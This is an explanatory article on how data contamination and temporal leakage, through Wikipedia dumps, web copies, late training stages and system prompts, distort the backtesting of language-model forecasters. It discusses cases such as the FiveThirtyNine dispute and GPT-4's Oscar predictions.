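# Data contamination of language models through Wikipedia and web text, and its effect on forecasting and benchmark results

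## What is data contamination, and why does it matter for forecasts?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer tunes it on a body of text, called the training corpus, until its predictions are good. This process teaches the model facts as well as grammar. If the corpus held thousands of articles on an election, for example, the model will usually name the winner when asked.

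This causes trouble when the same corpus contains the answers to a test, because the score may then reflect memory instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this data contamination. It is especially serious in forecasting, because a forecaster that has already read about an event isn't predicting it. Testers still often ask models to "predict" past events, for good practical reasons, and the web is full of text about how those events turned out.

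### Training text and its dates

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the model's training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Common Crawl is the only large public dataset it lists. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl.

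Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages; the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion. Wikipedia gets into training corpora through such crawls and through dumps, which are copies of a whole source taken at one time. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, regularly publishes dumps of the encyclopedia for anyone to download. For forecasting, the date of the dump matters more than the date an article first appeared. Editors may start an article on an election a year before the vote, but a dump from the week after the vote contains the same article with the winner in its opening lines.

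Developers publish a date for the end of a model's training data, called the reported cutoff, mainly so that users know when answers may be out of date. For example, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may lack information about anything after their cutoffs. Forecasting researchers use the date to separate outcomes a model could have seen from outcomes it could not, but it works less well for this stricter purpose.

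A model can have two official cutoff dates. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a newer model, Anthropic explains that the first kind of date is the point up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". A tester who assumed that the training data ended in February would wrongly treat five months of outcomes as unseen.

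Developers also keep collecting some data after the reported cutoff. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the model's training summary reports web crawling until about May and the latest data collection on 6 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for that older model, but the latest data listed in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) date from February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026, but some of the model's data date from as late as July. This does not prove that the models learned news from the extra months, because the late data could be code, synthetic exercises or user feedback, and the summaries do not break the data down by date and type. But it is consistent with the conclusion in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) that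 cutoffs are "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

Researchers can also estimate a model's cutoff date from its output. This effective cutoff is the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that best matches the model's knowledge, and it may differ from the reported cutoff.

### What counts as contamination

Contamination is information in a model's training data that gives away answers to a test the model is scored on. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) formally defines it about as broadly, as any leaked information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item.

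In the simplest case, someone puts a file of test questions and answers on the web, a crawler copies it, and the test enters the training corpus word for word. Palavalli and colleagues call this verbatim contamination. They also list altered copies, such as part of the test, the answers without the questions, a paraphrase, or a multiple-choice version of an open-ended test. They generally don't count a corpus that contains only the questions, and they don't count training on similar tasks, although both can raise a score.

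Text seldom has to copy a forecasting test to contaminate it. For example, a test might ask, "Will the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo win the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize?" The Nobel committee announced in October 2024 that the group had won. A newspaper article about the announcement reveals the answer, even though it contains no test question or answer key and may not share a single phrase with the test.

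Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the mechanism as a common cause, in which an event both settles the question and leads people to write about it. If the developer trains on what they wrote, the training data contains the answer even though nobody copied the test into it. Searching the data for the wording of the question will therefore find nothing. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's output probabilities whether a given text was in its training data, also targets particular texts, and Zhang and Stadie judge that such methods largely miss leaked outcomes.

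Whether an article counts as contamination depends on the test. "Who won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize?" is a fair trivia question, and a model can answer it only if its corpus contained the fact. But if the test asks for a forecast of the winner as of September 2024, an article naming the winner is contamination. One can therefore certify a corpus as clean only for a particular test with particular dates.

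### Backtests and temporal leakage

The best way to test a forecaster, according to Paleka and colleagues, is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers. The wait can last months or years, and models do not stay current that long. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 on the European market on 23 April 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. One-year forecasts made by GPT-5.5 at its launch could not be scored until more than seven months after GPT-6 Astra came out.

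Researchers use backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events as of a past date and the tester already knows the outcomes. The tester can score the forecasts immediately, and a developer can compare each new version of the model with the last on the same questions.

Financial analysts have long backtested trading rules on old prices, and they can withhold the later prices from the rule. A tester cannot withhold later text from a language model that has already been trained on it, and can only instruct the model to answer as though the later months had not happened. The alternative is a dated model, which its developer trains only on text from before a fixed date so that it should not know later outcomes. A dated model has to be built separately, and testing it cannot show how well an existing commercial model forecasts.

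Three dates govern a backtest. The as-of date is the past date from which the model must pretend to forecast. The resolution date is the date on which the outcome becomes known. The third is the training cutoff, the end of the training data. Here is how they would fall if a tester put the Nobel question to Claude Haiku 4.5, taking Anthropic's later date as the true cutoff:

| Date | Role in the backtest | What happens |
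|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | As-of date | The model must answer as if this were today |
| October 2024 | Resolution date | The Nobel committee announces the winner |
| July 2025 | Training cutoff | The training data end |
| After 15 October 2025 | Day of the test | Anthropic has released the model, and the tester knows the answer |

Temporal leakage is the contamination of a forecast by information from after the as-of date. In finance it is usually called lookahead bias. A forecaster on 1 September could not have read the ten months of text published between the as-of date and the cutoff. The outcome itself can leak through training if the question resolves after the as-of date and no later than the cutoff, as it does here. If the question had resolved in December 2025, after the cutoff, the corpus could not have contained the result.

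Leakage comes in degrees. Zhang and Stadie call it answer leakage when the model has memorised the outcome, and evidence leakage when it has absorbed later information that only points towards the outcome. A late-2024 report about the group's travel plans for Oslo, where the prize ceremony takes place, would be such evidence even if it never mentioned the prize.

When people say that a model "knew the future", the model usually knew an outcome from after the as-of date but before its true cutoff. That outcome was in the future only by the rules of the exercise. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 might name the 2024 laureate when asked to pretend that it is September 2024.

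Paleka and colleagues describe a possible case of a model knowing an outcome from after its reported cutoff. They asked an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, when presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, and it gave no date. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That could mean that the training data ran later than reported. It could also be a good guess, as they concede, since the press was already discussing a November meeting in October. A model's release date sets a firmer limit, because its training data cannot include text written after that date. Even then, a developer can add later facts through the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, or through a search tool.

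### Scoring a forecast

Most of the research on leakage measures forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

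Suppose one forecaster gave Nihon Hidankyo a probability of 0.30 and another gave 0.65. The group won, so *y* is 1. The first forecaster scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. If the group had lost, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.4225, and the first forecaster would have had the better score.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, their expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Knowing the outcome lets a forecaster reduce both terms to zero, which is impossible without that knowledge when the question is uncertain.

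Squaring the error also means that even slight leakage of the outcome can improve a score a great deal. Moving the forecast from 0.30 to 0.65 covers half the distance to certainty but removes three quarters of the penalty. Zhang and Stadie base their formula for score inflation on this property.

Average Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because a low average may just mean that the questions were easy. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who knows only how often a type of event occurs will average about 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Testers therefore often compare the model with a crowd forecast, the combined probability that human forecasters or a prediction market gave before the question resolved. If the crowd gave 0.30 in the Nobel example and the model gave 0.65, the model's Brier score was 0.3675 better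 than the crowd's. The difference would be the same whether the model weighed the evidence better or its corpus contained the October newspapers.

### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into three components, including skill and leakage. Skill is the ability to turn legitimate information into good probabilities, and it is what the tester wants to measure. Leakage is the part of the score that comes from memorised information about outcomes. A model cannot memorise outcomes that haven't happened yet, so one whose score comes from leakage will do worse on questions about the future than its backtest suggests.

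The remaining factor, recency, is a model's legitimate advantage on questions close to its cutoff, where its background knowledge is fresh. On the Nobel question, a model whose corpus ended in August 2024 would be better informed than one whose corpus ended in 2022, because it would have that summer's news to draw on, though neither could have memorised the result.

A model can forecast worse on later questions because its background knowledge is more out of date, and this can look just like leakage. The usual check for contamination compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treats better results on the earlier questions as a warning, so it can flag an uncontaminated model. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.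 Four of the five did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 Brier points. Attributing this to recency assumes that the documented cutoffs mark the end of the training data, which is not safe to assume for every model. Zhang and Stadie therefore also compared all five over one common period, where the gaps shrank together, as one would expect if they came from the choice of period rather than from memorised outcomes.

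## How does text about later events get into training data?

A web page can change long after it is first published, but a crawler or dump records only the version it finds on the day of copying. Most of the known ways that text about later events gets into training data result from this. In the others, developers add newer data late in training or put recent facts into the instructions that accompany each conversation.

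### A Wikipedia article before and after the outcome

On 8 September 2022, at 17:31 UTC, the BBC announced that Queen Elizabeth II had died. Wikipedia's article "Elizabeth II" still described her as the reigning monarch. According to Input's *Who the hell updated Queen Elizabeth II's Wikipedia page so quickly?*, an editor who mostly worked on sports pages changed "is" to "was" at 17:32. Editors made more than 55 further edits over the next 15 minutes, adding news sources, putting the length of the reign in the summary box and removing the Queen from the "living people" category. At the peak, according to Michigan Public's *Fastest 'was' in the West* (2022), people were saving more than 300 versions at once.

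The article's creation date stayed the same throughout. A developer who selected only articles created before 2022 to avoid later text would still have included this one, with its mention of the death.

Suppose a tester asks a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. The March 2020 version of her Wikipedia article describes her as alive, but the March 2023 version includes her date of death, which answers the question. Developers have trained models on Wikipedia dumps from both months. The 2020 dump is in the Pile and the 2023 dump is in RedPajama, both of which are public training corpora.

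Once editors add an event's outcome to a Wikipedia article, it usually stays there. *ExAnte* (2025), which tests whether models can use only what people knew before a given date, relies on this. It compares a version of a Wikipedia page from before the date with a later one, and counts a fact as leaked if it appears only in the later version. The paper found that comparing just these two versions worked about as well as tracking every revision in between. A Wikipedia dump taken years after an event therefore contains about as much information about the outcome as one taken the following week.

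Wikipedia keeps its old revisions, but developers rarely train on them. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) explains that the usual download contains the current text of each article, and the edit history is available separately. Anyone who uses the usual download therefore gets the current account of the 2020 US election. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) used the revision records to rebuild Wikipedia as it stood on 31 December of each year from 2004 to 2023, which shows that the problem is avoidable for Wikipedia.

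A Wikipedia page with a recent creation date can also contain old text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sampled pages created since January 2024 to get text that the open model OLMo 2 could not have memorised. The paper warns that editors sometimes re-create a deleted page, which gives its old text a new creation date.

### Copies on other sites and pages with old dates

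Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, and many of the copies are never updated. The copy of *Mike Johnson (Louisiana politician)* on iiab.live still describes Johnson as vice chair of the House Republican Conference, which was correct until the House elected him Speaker on 25 October 2023. A crawler that visits both sites today will collect one version of the article from before the vote and one from after it.

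Copies can therefore bring old text into a new crawl. They can also add outcomes that a developer thought they had excluded from the corpus. For example, if a developer combines an official Wikipedia dump from before an event with a web crawl from after it, the crawl may include another site's updated copy of the same article, which gives the result.

News sites and blogs also revise pages without changing the publication date at the top. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Sometimes the article is unchanged, but a sidebar or reader's comment contains later information. Older pages have had more time to accumulate such additions, which may be why *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found later information more often when the as-of date was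 earlier. Scanned books can also contain text added later, such as the library stamps and catalogue numbers that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports having to remove.

The date a page was crawled is more reliable than the date shown on it, but it only sets an upper limit on how recent the page's information can be. A page collected in January 2024 can't describe an event from October 2024, but it may well describe the world as it was in 2019.

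### Dating a model's knowledge of Wikipedia

A large corpus can thus hold many versions of one article. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff and a way to estimate it from the version that a model predicts best. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if it chose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity. A model trained mostly on copies of "Elizabeth II" from before September 2022 should give the version with "is" a lower perplexity than the version with "was".

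Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

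The results depended heavily on the corpus. Three model families trained on the Pile (Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J) had a sharp low point in March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia dump. RedPajama's corpus included a dump from March 2023, but its model's low point was in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

FalconRW's developer trained it only on web pages and excluded wikipedia.org, so that others could add a clean copy of the encyclopedia later. The model still had a low point around January 2020, because the corpus contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

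To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched almost 4 trillion tokens of public training data for passages resembling the 5,000 articles. They matched each passage to the monthly version it most resembled and discarded passages that would need more than 20% of their text changed to match it exactly. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia text they found came from versions older than 2023. Most of it entered the dataset through web crawls. Even recent crawls contained old text, because many pages in a 2023 crawl have not been updated for years.

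Older versions also tended to appear several times, while each article in the official dump usually appeared once. Developers try to remove repeated text, a process called deduplication, but their software can miss copies that differ slightly. FalconRW's corpus has two passages from the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers. C4, another public web corpus, has two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in spacing. RedPajama's web data even has ten exact copies of one version of the article on Adam Sandler.

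The Pile's developers, by contrast, deliberately included their Wikipedia dump three times. Pythia's developers trained one set of models on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Without the extra copies, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

In all of these mismatches, the models' information from Wikipedia was as old as the reported cutoff or older. *Dated Data* shows that a cutoff is not one sharp date, but people who cite it as evidence that models have information about events after their reported cutoffs are misreading it.

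A model is not necessarily safe to backtest from its effective cutoff, because that date depends on where most of the training text lies, and a single later document can leak information. RedPajama's model matched mid-2019 best, but its training data also included all of Wikipedia as of March 2023, which covered Queen Elizabeth II's death in 2022.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the perplexity method to five models with training data up to December 2023. The method gave dates of September 2018 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B. The original series of article versions stops in April 2023, but that could explain at most eight months of the gap of about five years between these dates and the end of the training data.

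They also tried a method based on verb tense. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" and looked for the first year in which "is", "are" and "will" together became more probable than "was" and "were". Across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method. They count the 2.7 years as error, which seems a little unfair because the perplexity method was designed to date one source. If a model's Wikipedia text is mostly old and its other web text is not, the perplexity method could easily date its Wikipedia text to 2019 while the verb-tense method gives 2023.

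### Wikipedia in recent corpora

Developers who publish their training data now often give a separate date for each source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists these for the main stage of training:

| Source | Latest data | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | December 2024 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | December 2024 | 13.6% |
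| Mathematical web pages | September 2024 | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | April 2023 | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | March 2023 | 0.04% |

The Wikipedia dump is 21 months older than the newest web pages. The developers took it from their earlier corpus, *Dolma* (2024). *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) observes that many projects reuse outdated copies of Wikipedia that someone else has already processed.

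Even when training data is openly documented, the date of its text can be unclear. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the previous model's Wikipedia text also came from Dolma, which would date it to March 2023. But the researchers who tested OLMo 2 for memorised text date it to December 2023. A tester choosing questions from the summer of 2023 would need to know which date is right.

Using an old Wikipedia dump doesn't keep later Wikipedia text out of a corpus that also includes newer web pages. Olmo 3's developers mention blocking only spam and adult sites, so their crawls could still have collected Wikipedia pages, or copies of them, from as late as December 2024.

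Deduplication determines which of these versions stay in the training data. Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages within the remaining pages, which reduced the dataset from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. This rule makes sense for building an up-to-date model but is unhelpful for backtesting, because if a page changed only slightly after an event, only the version that includes the outcome is kept.

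*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model whose developers added web crawls month by month and checked each new month against the text they already had. Judging by this order, they probably dropped the new text when they found a match. If so, their corpus favours older versions. Keeping the newer version would also be reasonable, and a tester could not tell from a single reported cutoff which rule a developer had used.

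### Later stages of training

Wikipedia's tiny share in the Olmo 3 table understates its influence on many models, because developers often give it more weight late in training. After the main stage, called pretraining, they commonly run a shorter one on selected, higher-quality text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up about 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents that the developers reused the same text, unchanged, in the next stage, where it made up between 3.6% and 7.1% of the tokens, depending on the size of the mixture. In the largest mixture, the model trained on it four times. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) also describes giving Wikipedia extra weight in a late stage.

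Repeating an old dump late in training strengthens old knowledge, but adding newer text at that stage moves the true cutoff. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model whose developers trained on their most recent data last. A Wikipedia dump from August 2026 and two Common Crawl snapshots from the same year made up a quarter of the final 1.5 billion tokens. The developers had removed benchmark questions from their data by matching runs of 13 tokens, but that filter would miss an article reporting an election result.

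Larger projects do this too. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers switched partway through pretraining to an updated corpus that included newly available data.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied their verb-tense test to OLMo 2 at different points in its training. The current year implied by the model's verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage, then moved to 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training data for the two stages shifted in the same way, which makes the data a likely cause.

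In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found possible traces of separate training stages in commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical test to find dates at which the scores suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. The second drop was close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025.

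They suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial round of training, with a smaller amount of newer text added later. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude declined to answer more often after the first drop (47% of the time, up from 29%), and people have had less time to write about recent events, so even a corpus collected all at once would contain less about them. Whatever the cause, the model still answered many questions about 2023 and 2024, so a test that assumed a February 2023 cutoff would have had a good deal of leakage.

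The test found only one drop for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, in September 2023, although the stated cutoff is in mid-2024. When prompted for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021, so models' answers about their own cutoffs are evidently poor evidence of the actual dates.

After these stages, a developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a reported cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, so preference data collected later can leak a little information about events after that cutoff. Most companies don't publish these data, so it is hard to say how much.

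Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning data contains little text about later events. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train models without knowledge of later events, in which another model checked every fine-tuning example and removed those that mentioned real events, real people, specific dates or popular culture. Most examples in every dataset remained, because they dealt with things like formatting, mathematics and code. But these were public instruction datasets, and conversations with a company's users probably contain more news.

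A small amount of fine-tuning can change what year a model says it is. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied gave scattered answers when asked for the current year, averaging between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards they always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

Further training on older text doesn't reliably remove what a model has learned about later events. Drinkall and colleagues took a small model trained on text up to 2022 and trained it further on text from earlier years. It still gave unrealistically high probabilities to the names of national leaders well before they took office, and to the word "COVID-19" before the pandemic.

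### What developers say about their cutoffs

Model documentation usually gives a single month as the cutoff, if it gives a date at all. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) lists September 2025 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that they collected some data after their stated cutoffs, but they don't disclose which stage of training used it.

*Re-Search* (2026) lists the training data cutoffs of six recent models. One is an estimate, because Qwen reports no cutoff for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An outside audit of that model's behaviour estimated December 2024. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developer's summary indicates that data collection ended around May 2025, but the same audit estimated an effective cutoff of July 2025.

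The DeepSeek estimate is only two months later than the documented cutoff, but it deserves more attention from forecasters than the large gaps in *Dated Data*. It suggests that the model knows about events after that date, which would spoil a backtest. Such an audit infers the cutoff from the model's answers and could easily be off by a couple of months, so the estimate is a reason for caution rather than proof. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after a stated cutoff, which would cover a discrepancy of this size.

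### Facts in system prompts

Later facts can also reach a model without any training. Companies usually begin each conversation in their apps with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they can edit at any time. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked 2025 prompt for Anthropic's Claude app. The model's knowledge reportedly ended in November 2024, but the prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025.

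Anthropic presumably added the sentence to keep Claude from giving users out-of-date answers. But anyone who used the app to backtest questions about American politics as of December 2024 would have given the model information from after that date. The prompt also mentioned semiconductor export restrictions in 2025, which could have helped it answer questions about trade.

Strictly speaking, this is temporal leakage rather than contamination, because the information is in the conversation and not in the training data. Studying the corpus would therefore not reveal it. Testers can avoid it fairly easily by running the model through a programming interface with a prompt they wrote themselves and keeping a record of exactly what the prompt contained.

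## When have models appeared to know the future?

A model's correct answer may come from training text that reports the outcome or from a good guess, so the evidence for leakage is strongest when nobody could have guessed the outcome. If a leaked event came after the model's stated cutoff, and not just after the as-of date, the stated cutoff is wrong.

### The FiveThirtyNine dispute

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it forecast about as well as crowds of experienced human forecasters, which they counted as superhuman. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news articles, list reasons for and against an event, and estimate its probability. They tested it on 177 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events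 after October 2023, which they took to be the end of GPT-4o's training data. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%.

Even without leakage, this result supports a tie at most. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field by Metaculus, gives Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. But the bot scored 0.0999 before its developers recalibrated its forecasts by adjusting all the probabilities with a fitted formula to correct for over- or underconfidence. They didn't recalibrate the crowd's forecasts.

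Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141, according to results quoted in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. Halawi also argued that the assumed cutoff was wrong, because GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House, the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset.

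The House elected Johnson on 25 October 2023, inside the stated cutoff month, so training data that ran to 31 October could include the result and still match the model's documentation. If the test included this question, Phan and colleagues started their test period too early, and the answer was probably in the training data. That would be a flaw in the test, but it wouldn't show that GPT-4o had any information from after October.

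Halawi's scores are the more serious problem for the superhuman claim. The second set of questions was harder, since the crowd also scored worse on it, but the bot's score worsened more than the crowd's. The recalibrated bot was 0.002 better than the crowd on the first set, and the bot was 0.054 worse on the second. That 0.054 is about the same as the difference between the bot's score and the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time.

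Memorised outcomes probably explain only part of this change. A few extra weeks of training data could reveal the answers only to questions that resolved in those weeks, and Phan and colleagues included at least one question, on an Israeli attack on Iran, that ran until May 2024. Commenters suspected that the bot's search tool was also returning articles with later updates. One commenter wanted somebody else to check the replication's method before trusting such a poor result, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the replication as informal.

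Dan Hendrycks, one of the bot's developers, stood by the word "superhuman" in replies to critics, and the team said it had screened out leaked articles more carefully than people assumed. Paleka and colleagues confirm that the system had a filter for articles that obviously contained later information, though they consider such filters imperfect. The announcement on the Center's website carries no correction.

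### A summit and an earthquake

Two other observations about GPT-4o concern events in November 2023, after its stated cutoff month. One is the exchange about Biden and Xi that Paleka and colleagues published. The model first answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting in 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it described a "planned meeting" and then stated in the next sentence that the two leaders had met on 15 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco.

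The governments didn't announce the meeting until 8 November, so a model that had read the announcement must have had training data from after October. But the model could also have guessed, because the summit was scheduled long before and left only a few possible dates for the meeting. The instruction also implied that the model ought to know about November, which may have encouraged it to state a guess as a fact. The odd mixture of "planned" and "met" fits a guess at least as well as a memory.

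One exchange can't settle this. Repeating it many times would show whether the model always gave 15 November or sometimes gave the 14th or 16th. A better test would be to ask about November events that nobody could have foreseen.

One such event was an earthquake in November 2023. Scott Alexander's newsletter *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that people who questioned GPT-4o during the FiveThirtyNine dispute, notably the AI researcher Neel Nanda, found that it seemed aware of the earthquake. This would be better evidence than either the speakership or the summit, but the newsletter doesn't give the questions or the answers. Earthquakes happen somewhere every month, and a model may answer yes to a leading question. If GPT-4o gave the place, date and death toll unprompted, its training data almost certainly covered the earthquake, but if it only agreed that there had been one, that would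 be very weak evidence.

### Oscar winners in made-up stories

In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested GPT-4 in April and May 2023 on the Academy Awards of March 2022, which took place after the model's reported cutoff of September 2021. They asked it directly which nominee was most likely to win each award. They also asked it to write a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Both prompts listed the nominees, and research assistants ran each one 100 times.

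| Award and actual winner | Correct when asked directly | Correct in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Best actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Best actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Best picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

When asked directly, GPT-4 often declined to choose or named several people. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making predictions and that asking for fiction got around the restriction. They read the results as evidence of real forecasting ability.

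The percentages look more impressive than they are, because 100 runs of one prompt are not 100 separate predictions. The older GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons best supporting actor in 83% of its stories, but Simmons lost, so a model can evidently give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. Counting each award once, GPT-4's most common answer was right for all four acting awards and wrong for best picture. Someone picking at random from five nominees in each category would get all four acting awards right one time in 625. An informed guesser would do better, since Smith was already a strong contender in 2021.

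OpenAI says in a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that both pretraining and later training used "a small amount of more recent data" than September 2021. This is a reason to suspect leakage, because even a small sample of text from 2022 could easily mention that year's Oscars, which got enormous coverage after Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage.

Pham and Cunningham checked whether the models knew about later events. They asked for the semi-finalists and winner of the 2022 college basketball tournament, winning lottery numbers, and the top-grossing films of early 2022, and the models failed every time. They also had GPT-4 write a speech in which the head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, listed a year of inflation figures. On average, the figures were closer to what consumers had expected at the time than to actual inflation. The figures became less accurate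 when the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 had read much news from 2022, but they can't rule out a few articles about the Oscars. The weak result for best picture counts against leakage, because most reports of the ceremony would have named *CODA*. Still, it is hard to see how GPT-4 could have named Kotsur the winner in every story using only text from before October 2021. I think a partial leak is more likely, though the experiment can't confirm it.

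Whatever the explanation, the results cast doubt on the common check of asking a model directly about events after its cutoff. Testers sometimes take a refusal or a wrong answer as evidence that the model doesn't know about those events. That inference is unsafe because GPT-4's answers changed greatly with the form of the request, as GPT-4o's did in the Biden–Xi exchange.

### COVID-19 in forecasts from 2019

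Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, designed a test that largely avoids the problem of lucky guesses. They start by dividing an outcome into two parts:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *μ* is the best forecast anyone could make from the information available at the time, and *ε* is the part nobody could have predicted. A legitimate forecast can't be correlated with *ε*, so a model whose forecasts are correlated with it must be using later information. Researchers usually can't observe *ε* separately, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for words and events that were almost entirely unpredictable.

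To test whether a model would use knowledge of later events, researchers chose the word "COVID-19", which the World Health Organization introduced in February 2020. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave Meta's model Llama 2 70B the first 2,000 characters of each call, its date and the company's name. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call and to predict the company's risks for 2020.

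The word "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers even though the model had been instructed to ignore later information. In one example, based on a call by the video company Zoom on 5 September 2019, the model listed the COVID-19 pandemic among the risks and mentioned competition as more companies moved to remote work. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the instruction, the share of answers with "COVID-19" rose to 12.2%, so the instruction had cut the most obvious leakage nearly in half.

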